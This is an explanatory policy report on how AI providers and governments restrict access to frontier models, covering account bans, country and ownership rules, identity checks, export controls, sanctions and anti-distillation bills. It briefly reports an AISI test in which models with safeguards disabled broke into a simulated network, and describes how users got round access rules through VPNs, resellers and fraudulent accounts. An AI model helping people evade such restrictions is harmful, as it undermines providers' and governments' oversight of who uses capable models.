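# Restricting access to frontier AI models: named actors or whole countries

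## What does it mean to restrict access by actor or by country?

The companies that build the most capable AI models do not serve everyone, and governments sometimes order them to restrict access further. An *actor-level restriction* denies access to an identified person, account, company or group. A *blanket restriction* denies access to everyone in a country or of a nationality, regardless of what they have done. Both kinds of restriction matter most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *provider* is the company that refuses the customer, and may be the model's developer or a cloud company that serves another company's model.

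The stakes rose in December 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for the newer model. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do.

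### How people reach a frontier model

Most people use a chat product such as ChatGPT, an app or website where they type a request and read the answer. Software developers use an *API*, which lets their software send requests to a model on the provider's servers and receive answers. Businesses can also go through a cloud company. For example, a firm that already rents computing from Amazon can request access to Anthropic's Claude models in Amazon's console, though the choice of models varies by region, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. Some customers buy from a *reseller*, an intermediary that sells access to a provider's model, with or without the provider's permission.

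In all these cases the model stays on a server that the provider controls. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options on a scale, from closed models that no outsider can use, through hosted apps and APIs, to models whose weights, data and code are free for anyone to take.

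A provider can withdraw access to a model only if it hosts the model. Each request reaches the provider's server under some account, so the provider can inspect it and refuse the next one. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) is an early argument for keeping models hosted in this way. It proposed that developers ask how to structure access to a model, through controlled dealings at arm's length, and left open whether companies or governments should make the decisions. After the provider withdraws access, the customer keeps every answer already received.

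Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a stored or reposted copy. That person can also remove the model's safeguards. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly put to military use even though the licence prohibited it. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect as publication, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

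Open-weight models also limit what any restriction can achieve, because a user who can run one loses at most the difference between the best hosted model and the best downloadable one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put that difference at less than a year of progress. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months during 2025. It later found a shorter lag, but cautioned that open-weight developers might not match the jumps that the newest hosted models had since made. A lag of several months can matter a lot. In April 2026 a model had only just beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten the hardened one, so a user eight months behind would not yet have had a model that could do so.

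### From one account to a whole nationality

The narrowest restriction is a ban on a single account. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI described banning a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help planning a covert online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model had refused.

A provider can also refuse access to a named organisation. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba because it suspected them of copying its models. The case appears in *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026), an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

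Governments also keep lists of names, and what a listed company can still buy depends on the list. The US Commerce Department's *Entity List* names foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. *Blocking sanctions*, which the US Treasury imposes, go further by freezing a party's assets and barring US persons from dealing with it. The Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies with likely ties to China's military is much less restrictive, since it mainly limits what the US Department of Defense itself may buy. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the 1260H list, but OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply AI services to the three companies' Singapore subsidiaries. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* describes these sales as entirely legal.

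An *ownership rule* extends a restriction to companies that a restricted party owns or controls, wherever they are registered. When Anthropic adopted one in September 2025, it already barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the bar to organisations controlled by owners in such places, including any that companies headquartered there own by more than 50%, directly or through other firms. This rule widened a country restriction, but a provider could equally attach one to a list of names, so that it would cover a listed company's subsidiary in Singapore.

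The simplest country rules depend on where a request comes from. In June 2024 OpenAI warned users in China and some other countries that it would take further steps from 9 July to block API traffic from unsupported regions. Many Chinese start-ups had been building products on the API even though ChatGPT was not available in mainland China, according to a Chinese newspaper report carried by ThePrint. OpenAI's policy still depends largely on the user's location. It does not allow direct access from within China, but the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it lets certain Chinese-owned companies use its tools in countries where it can monitor them for misuse.

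The broadest restriction so far was based on nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recounts that Anthropic suspended access for all customers, including Americans, to avoid the difficulties of complying. Access returned on 1 July.

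"By country" can refer to where a person is, where their employer has its headquarters, who owns the employer, or which passport the person holds. These criteria often give different results for the same person. Under a restriction on China, a Chinese citizen who works for a French bank in Paris would be barred only if the rule applied to citizenship. A French colleague on a month's assignment in Shanghai would be barred only if it applied to location.

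All these rules admit anyone they do not exclude. Under *vetted access*, the provider instead refuses everyone except users it has approved in advance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes vetted access among its safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities because it reduces the number of people who can attempt abuse. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such programmes for cybersecurity work.

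All of these restrictions, except a ban on an account for its own conduct, require the provider to learn something about the customer that the customer may want to hide. Banks have long had this problem, and they address it with "know your customer" (*KYC*) checks. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), the international standard calls for banks to verify who a client is, identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the business), and understand the purpose of the business relationship. *Identity checks* at an AI provider do the same job, before or during service. The provider can get a rough idea of a customer's location from a network address at almost no cost, but checking ownership and citizenship requires documents and someone to examine them.

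### What a restriction is for

People who support the same restriction may want different things from it. In announcing its ownership rule, Anthropic cited legal and regulatory risk, the chance that Chinese companies would have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and the chance that they would use Claude to advance their own AI and compete with American firms. A rule can address one of these concerns well and another badly, so it helps to consider them separately.

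Harmful use is the most familiar worry. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. The usual examples are hacking and covert propaganda. The risk depends on the user's intention and what the model lets them do.

Slowing a rival's AI development is a different aim, and the people affected may not intend any harm. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who asks Claude to find a bug in training software is using it as paying customers everywhere do. If the purpose is to hold that company back, the reason to refuse access is that the model helps with ordinary work like this.

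Another concern is protecting commercial property, mainly from *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor distils their models, since the competitor gets some of the benefit of expensive research for the price of the answers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies, which compete hard with one another, have begun to share information about distillation attempts that break their terms. Distillation by a Chinese laboratory both violates property and helps a rival, so discussions of it tend to merge the two concerns. Either can arise without the other. An American start-up that distils Claude takes Anthropic's property without helping China, while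 the Chinese engineer with the bug gets help without copying anything.

Finally, a provider may restrict access simply because the law requires it. Success then means compliance, even if the restriction achieves nothing else.

The Singapore sales show how far these purposes can diverge. The sales are legal, and the Atlantic Council notes that Google's terms for Singapore and Hong Kong forbid distillation, so its property has some protection on paper. But Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent can still use the models for work other than distillation, so legal compliance and Google's terms do little to slow them.

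OpenAI's country rule has a different weakness, which is that users can disguise their location. In *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026), the company described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their users connected through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, and produced short comments and political cartoons attacking US technology policy and tariffs. The country rule may well discourage a Chinese software company from building its products openly on OpenAI's API, because the company would need a dependable connection and a contract. But the rule did not keep out a few propagandists with VPNs, and OpenAI had to find and ban their accounts one by one.

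Even a well-targeted refusal can keep a model out of the planning of an operation but fail to stop the operation itself. After ChatGPT declined to help plan the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, the same user asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI also found signs that the wider effort relied partly on locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

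### Two kinds of error

Any rule about access will sometimes let in someone dangerous and sometimes shut out someone harmless. Statisticians would call these false negatives and false positives. Each kind of restriction has its own typical examples of both:

| Restriction | What decides the case | Someone dangerous it lets in | Someone harmless it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single account | What the user did | The same person with a new account | A security tester whose work looks like an attack |
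| Named organisation | Whom the user works for | A subsidiary under another name | An employee with no part in the misconduct |
| Ownership rule | Who owns or controls the company | A firm that hides its real owners | An ordinary business with a majority owner in a barred country |
| Country | Where the user or company is | A hostile user who disguises their location | A student or a small shop |
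| Nationality | The user's citizenship | A citizen who works for a foreign power | A foreign engineer on the provider's own staff |
| Vetted access | Whether the provider approved the user | An approved user who turns hostile | Anyone who never applied, or who lacks the right papers |

Broad rules shut out more harmless people, but it is harder to tell how many more dangerous ones they stop, because the people a rule targets often have the strongest reasons to get round it. In an invented example, a country has a million would-be users, 100 of them dangerous. A country rule shuts out the 999,900 harmless users, and if half of the dangerous ones evade it, 50 still get in. If the provider instead bans 50 named people, 40 correctly and 10 by mistake, and half of the 40 evade the ban, then 80 dangerous users get in (the 60 it never listed and 20 who evaded the ban) and 10 harmless ones are shut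 out. The country rule stops 30 more dangerous people and excludes 999,890 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each of the 30 could do, and the figure of 30 depends heavily on the assumed rate of evasion.

Counting these errors requires first deciding what the restriction is for. Refusing an Alibaba engineer who wants help with a shopping app is an error if the aim is to prevent hacking, but not if the aim is to slow Alibaba down.

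## Whom do the AI companies refuse to serve?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each list the countries where they offer their models, and they refuse everyone else by default. OpenAI doesn't publish a separate list of the places it rejects, and neither OpenAI nor Google gives reasons in its list for leaving out a particular country.

### Three country lists

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all omit China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba from their lists of supported countries, but they differ on at least four others. The table compares OpenAI's and Google's API lists with the omissions from Anthropic's list reported in Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency.

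| Country | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | Yes | No |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Yemen | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies are all American and have to obey the same sanctions and export laws. Yet Google serves Venezuela and OpenAI doesn't, so some of these omissions must be the companies' own choices.

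OpenAI and Google both leave Hong Kong and Macau off their lists of countries and regions they serve, and both include Singapore and Taiwan. But Google tells people outside its listed countries to try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. That may be why Google has terms for customers in Hong Kong.

The companies' policies differ most over Chinese-owned firms in Singapore. Neither OpenAI's list nor Google's has an ownership test, and both companies supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's policy excludes these subsidiaries because of who owns them.

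OpenAI enforces its list mainly by location and payment. According to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may suspend an account for using its services from an unsupported country or offering access there, and it blocks customers who pay with a method from outside its listed countries. Legitimate subscribers may also have trouble logging in while traveling, and can keep seeing the error message after they return home.

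The July 2024 block on API traffic from China enforced this list more strictly. Okhodjaev notes in a 2026 essay on AI access in Central Asia that China, Russia and the other affected countries were already off the list, though commentators often mistake the block for their removal. People in China could still reach ChatGPT and Claude through VPNs when Anthropic tightened its own rules in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*. By then China also had strong models of its own, including Qwen and DeepSeek.

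EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI requires approval for intermediary services that connect users directly to its models, such as routers that pass each request to one of several models. These services must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

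Anthropic announced its ownership rule on 4 September 2025, saying that companies from restricted regions were still getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The rule bars companies controlled from those regions, and ownership of more than 50% is one way to establish control. A Dublin firm that is 60% owned by a Shanghai parent is therefore barred. A joint venture split equally between an Irish and a Chinese company does not meet the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese partner had control.

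The Decoder reports that the rule took effect immediately and also covered customers who reach Claude through a cloud service. It could affect companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. OpenAI had imposed its own block the year before, which Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) overlooks when it calls Anthropic's rule the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's rule was the first by a major American AI company to refuse Chinese-owned customers outside China.

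An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor. The executive also accepted that some of the business would go to competitors. The figure is the company's own forecast, made as the rule came in, so it doesn't show what Anthropic lost.

Many Russian readers first learned of the policy in November 2026, when Telegram channels and news sites reported that from 12 November Anthropic would cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared archived versions of Anthropic's country list and found the May and November versions identical. The date came from Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which the company published on 8 October and described as mostly a clarification of existing rules.

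According to Meduza's summary of the rules, Anthropic refuses to serve people who are physically in an unsupported region. It also refuses companies registered there and their employees anywhere in the world, in addition to the companies covered by the ownership rule. In principle, an employee of a Russian bank who works from Lisbon may not use Claude, but a Russian citizen who works there for a Portuguese bank may.

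### Identity checks

Anthropic can apply these rules only if it knows who its customers are. In April 2026 it began asking some consumer account holders for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. A privacy policy covering the checks took effect on 8 July.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera to take a selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can consult when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

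Anthropic's earlier instructions covered only individuals. They listed creating an account from an unsupported location as one reason Anthropic might ban someone after a check. The later version also covers businesses, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

Unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported region can trigger a check by Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). By 12 November, Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed. Earlier, ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that the company had not said what share of users it would check.

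A passport is poor evidence of whether Anthropic's rules allow someone access. The rules depend on where a person is, whom they work for and who owns the employer, but a passport mainly establishes citizenship. An engineer in Berlin and another in Shanghai might both show Chinese passports, but the rules certainly exclude the engineer in Shanghai and may admit the one in Berlin.

Some users believe Anthropic closed their accounts because of their citizenship. In October 2026 Meduza reported complaints from people who said they lost their accounts after a check showed they held Russian passports. Users with Chinese passports described different outcomes to EconoTimes. One said that Anthropic approved them on 31 October, then reviewed them again on 12 November and closed the account. Others said they passed the check and kept using Claude, which suggests that Anthropic was not refusing all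 Chinese citizens. More likely, it considered the passport alongside other signals, such as earlier logins from China, but users' reports alone can't confirm this.

### How a company's rule differs from a law

A company can act more quickly than a government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers. The public comment period closed that April, and Okhodjaev, writing in mid-2026, found no final rule. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to start its own checks in the meantime.

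A company also has wide discretion to cut off customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make its country policy part of the contract and require customers to help verify their identity. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the policy, and may end the contract without giving a reason on 30 days' notice. A customer who objects must first try to settle the dispute informally for 45 days, after which either side can go to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. The terms exclude compensation for losses caused by a suspension.

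Anthropic's Usage Policy, which is separate from its country policy, covers what people do with Claude. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, the previous version let Anthropic cut off a user if it learned of a violation, while the version in force since 12 November requires only a suspicion. The new version also adds milder responses, including a warning. The *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers as well as to Anthropic's direct customers. Acting on suspicion helps stop a user who would otherwise do damage while the company gathered proof, but it raises the chance of refusing someone who did nothing wrong.

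AI companies lack the power to investigate their customers. Anthropic can ask a business for its registration number, but that may not reveal who owns the business through two or three other firms. It cannot compel a bank or a foreign registry to hand over records, as a government sometimes can. Its main penalty for a false answer is closing the account, which does little to deter a customer who would have been refused an account for telling the truth. In July 2026, Anthropic was stepping up its detection after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance still had access (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

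One company also cannot bind its rivals. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that loses access to Claude may be able to buy from OpenAI or Google the same day. If the purpose is to protect Claude from distillation, the firm's access to other models doesn't matter much. If the purpose is to slow the firm down, Anthropic's refusal sets it back only by the difference between Claude and the best model that someone else will sell it. A law could bar all American suppliers from selling to the firm at once.

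### Is a duty to help the state reason enough?

Of Anthropic's reasons for the ownership rule, only the legal duty to cooperate with the state applies to every Chinese-controlled company. Anthropic argues that a company will find the state's demands hard to resist wherever it operates and whatever its staff prefer, so the company's work with Claude could end up serving the Chinese military or intelligence services.

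If Anthropic is right about the law, a customer's good record is weak reassurance. A Chinese-owned logistics firm that has never misused Claude, and has no wish to, could still receive a government order next year, and its past conduct would not show how the firm would respond.

But a duty to help matters only as far as the firm has something useful to give. The logistics firm could hand over Claude's old answers about delivery routes, which would be worth little to an intelligence service, while a drone manufacturer could use Claude's help to build better drones. The best argument for refusing the logistics firm as well is that a state agency could borrow its account, since an established business would attract less suspicion than a stranger with a VPN. This argument is weaker the more easily the agency could get an account some other way.

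The legal duty to obey government orders also does not distinguish China from other countries. Anthropic's own commercial terms allow it to disclose a customer's confidential information when a law or court order requires it, and American companies in general must obey such orders. Anthropic is concerned with who gives the orders, and it calls China authoritarian and adversarial. That concern is reasonable, but it is a political judgement about a government. The legal duty only explains how a hostile government could reach Claude through a private company.

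The rule is also broader than the argument for it. Anthropic justifies it mostly by citing concerns about China, but the rule applies to companies controlled from any place where Anthropic does not offer its products. If Sputnik's list of those places is correct, a restaurant chain in Madrid majority-owned by a Venezuelan company is not allowed to use Claude to write its menus. Neither military use nor distillation seems to be a concern in that case.

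Anthropic also cites distillation, but an AI laboratory has commercial reasons to copy a stronger model even if nobody compels it to. This concern applies only to customers who build models, and Anthropic's terms already forbid all customers from training a competing one. An ownership rule may still help, because turning away a likely copier is easier than proving copying afterwards. This is a reason to refuse Chinese AI developers, but not Chinese-owned businesses that don't build models, such as hotels.

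The difficulty of screening companies individually is a better defence of such a broad rule. To refuse only the dangerous ones, Anthropic would have to find out what each company makes and whom it sells to, without a government's powers to investigate. A 50% ownership threshold is much easier to apply. Anthropic also gave up revenue for the rule, which suggests it wasn't acting purely out of self-interest, though it does benefit if its Chinese competitors fall behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called publicly for technological sanctions on China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). On balance, the legal duty is a good reason to ask who owns a customer, but it justifies refusing every customer over the threshold only if Anthropic can't practicably identify the dangerous ones.

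Other critics doubt that exclusion hurts China at all. In *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, a column in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Lo (2026) argued that cutting off non-Americans only draws the world's attention to China's open-source models. Lo was writing about the US government's order of June 2026, which affected customers everywhere. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's ownership rule, because a company like Alibaba, which develops Qwen, already knows about Chinese models. The Decoder predicted in 2025 that Chinese companies would probably go on relying on domestic models and that the rule might have little effect until American models pulled well ahead. The reports that Ant Group and ByteDance kept using Claude through overseas entities and cloud services count against that prediction, since the two companies would have had little reason to do so if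 domestic models had met all their needs.

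## What legal powers can a government use to deny access to a model?

The US government could try to make every American supplier refuse a customer by using its existing blacklists of foreign companies. But Congress wrote the underlying laws for physical goods, bank accounts and military purchasing, so a company can be on a blacklist and still be free to pay to query an American model.

### What each list forbids

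The Commerce Department can add a foreign party to the Entity List if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the party is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a relatively low threshold. In November 2026 Commerce moved to list Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. In the rule, Commerce did not claim that any diversion had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

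The licence requirement binds foreign suppliers as well as American ones, and Commerce will by default refuse any licence to supply Megaspeed. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer also known as Z.AI, has been on the list since January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation, so it cannot lawfully obtain controlled American chips without a licence. It is less clear whether listing also restricts a company's access to American models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that Commerce did not count API access among the items it controls. An American host might therefore lawfully keep answering a listed company's requests.

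Blocking sanctions prohibit dealing with a named party, whatever the product. They are usually based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (*IEEPA*), which a US president can invoke by declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury also applies the sanctions to companies if a named party owns at least 50% of them. A provider that sold a blocked company a subscription would break the law even if nothing it supplied counted as an export.

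CNAS makes this case for IEEPA, but later in the same paper it implies that IEEPA sanctions could not fully stop American hosts from processing a sanctioned company's requests. The wording of recent blocking sanctions supports the earlier view. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding Linwei, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as a company he founded, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three partnerships connected with MiraclePlus. The entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), prohibits all transactions with it except importing goods. A paid account with an American AI company would be a transaction, so it would need an exemption.

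Those sanctions were based on a newer law on trade secret theft, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. It gives the president less discretion than IEEPA does. Once the president identifies a foreign person who knowingly took part in or benefited from a significant theft that threatens US security or economic stability, he must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties.

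IEEPA also allows a milder order than a full block, one that forbids American companies to supply a named laboratory with AI services or computing power but leaves its bank accounts and other trade alone. Under either kind of order, the prohibition covers US persons and people on US territory. A Hong Kong reseller could keep serving a blocked laboratory, and the Treasury's main response would be to block the reseller too.

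The Defense Department can put a company on its 1260H list if it finds that the company is a Chinese military company. Limits on defence procurement from listed companies begin to take effect in 2026 and 2027, but private sales remain lawful. In December 2025 some members of Congress asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had alarmed officials in Washington that January. A listing would not have stopped American companies from selling DeepSeek access to a model, but the stigma might have deterred foreign investors and universities. Just Security regards that stigma as a large part of the list's value.

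### Is using a model remotely an export?

Governments developed export controls for things that cross a border. But when a user in Shanghai sends a request to a model on a server in Virginia, the model stays there and only its answer goes to Shanghai.

In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on the department's website at the end of June 2026.

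The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on model weights, so a developer might have needed a licence to send a copy of its model abroad. The rule did not cover answering a foreign customer's questions from a server at home, which does not transfer the weights. The Trump administration then adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule.

Commerce departed from its earlier opinions in June 2026, when its order to Anthropic treated API access as a controlled release. If the order's reasoning is right, American providers would seem to need a licence to serve Zhipu or any other company on the Entity List, which they would not need under the earlier opinions.

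The *Remote Access Security Act*, a House bill, would settle much of this by letting the Commerce Department regulate "remote access". The bill defines this as a foreign person's use, over a network, of a controlled item located elsewhere. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes access that results from negligence, which would give providers a reason to check their customers. The bill does not, however, lower the standard of intent for criminal liability.

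The bill would give Commerce a power but not require the department to use it. To use it, Commerce would have to write regulations and keep two congressional committees informed, but would not need their approval. It would also have to treat a hosted model as an item under its control. This is simple to do for a rented chip, but the law firm Mayer Brown describes controlling a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a new step. Mayer Brown also reads the bill as a sign that Congress doubts Commerce already has this authority.

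The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) a month earlier. In August another tracker, PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still showed the House bill in the Senate Banking Committee. Commerce has meanwhile acted on computing power without waiting for the bill. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for some Chinese use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

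### Proposals to punish named offenders

Most of the recent proposals respond to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese companies, but when it closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. Its supporters in Washington concluded that the government had to impose consequences beyond the loss of an account.

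The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum called NSTM-4, signed by Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office. The memorandum described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", mainly from China, but imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* says it committed the administration to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three laboratories and sent Beijing a formal message.

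A House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), goes further. It would give the administration 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" and which had sold them fraudulent access. The administration would also have to report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, update the report annually for three years, and publish a list of the attackers. The End-User Review Committee, which decides on Entity List additions, would vote by the same 210-day deadline on whether to add offenders and companies in which they own at least 50%. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to impose blocking sanctions under IEEPA.

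The bill as introduced on 15 April is more lenient on past conduct than its title suggests. The compulsory vote covers only attacks made after the first assessment is complete. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February would therefore not trigger it, although the president could still sanction the three companies for them. In effect, the bill gives the companies a chance to stop before the committee must consider them.

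The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, after moving most of the duties it gave the State Department to Commerce. The bill had gone no further by July. Just Security suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). H.R. 8283 and the Remote Access Security Act will both lapse if they do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

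Think tanks have proposed faster routes that rely on powers the president already has. The CNAS plan first targets intermediaries, the foreign resellers and routing services that pass requests to American models. Commerce would put those involved in documented distillation campaigns on the Entity List, and the president would declare an emergency under IEEPA. The Treasury would then fully block the intermediaries, and American companies would have to stop supplying AI services to the Chinese developers behind the campaigns. If the developers kept distilling American models, they would face full blocking sanctions too.

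Just Security had proposed a different sequence in March. It would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, then use an IEEPA order to cut off their American cloud computing and to block the resellers and the individual executives and engineers involved. Full sanctions on the laboratories would again come last. Resellers are the easier target diplomatically but the easiest to replace, and CNAS itself warns that they can dissolve and re-form under new names. DeepSeek can't change its name so easily, because its customers and investors know it by that name. The ban on services to the developers is therefore probably the strongest part of the CNAS plan.

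The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) memo *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommended considering the Entity List, and it looked to the 2022 intellectual property law as another option. That law applies to anyone who gave significant support to a theft, which could include resellers. It is unclear whether distillation steals a trade secret, because a provider sells its model's answers to anyone it accepts as a customer, and it is hard to see how something on public sale is a secret. IAPS argues that the model's capabilities, extracted in aggregate, might qualify, but admits that this would be a novel interpretation. A follow-up IAPS memo with the same title asked Congress to settle the question by writing into H.R. 8283 that offenders count as having engaged in trade secret theft.

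On 21 July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models had been distilled from American ones, and that it could impose sanctions if it found theft. *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best closed ones, that same month. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the alarm was misguided, according to *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Treasury does not appear to have published any findings since. The October sanctions over Google's secrets were a separate matter, concerning more than two thousand pages of confidential files that Ding had copied from inside the company.

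### Who might be punished by mistake?

Michelle Lopes Maldonado supports H.R. 8283 but thinks it defines the offence too broadly. Maldonado argues in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the definition relies on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between providers and change often.

The bill's text supports her claim. Suppose a graduate student in Brazil, with no connection to China, pays for an account in her own name and trains a small model on the answers, although the provider's terms forbid it. Under the bill as introduced, she has carried out a "model extraction attack", which makes any foreigner an "entity of concern", wherever they live. If the assessment identified her, her name would go on the public list.

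The bill's defenders can reply that it expressly protects training that follows the provider's terms and that sanctions are optional. No administration is likely to pursue the student. But her safety would depend on officials' judgment, and a better definition could guarantee it. Maldonado's definition would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. The CNAS definition covers only extraction at scale to develop models for a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. Either would exclude the student and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

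Evidence is a harder problem, because much of the public case against the Chinese laboratories comes from American companies that compete with them. Maldonado worries that the government would list names based on those companies' reports, and she wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing. Just Security counters that the bill would improve on present practice, since Entity List and IEEPA decisions already rest on undisclosed records, whereas an official assessment would give Congress something to examine. That is true, but Congress could see more than the accused would, because the bill allows a classified annex and forbids the government to publish model owners' confidential information without their permission.

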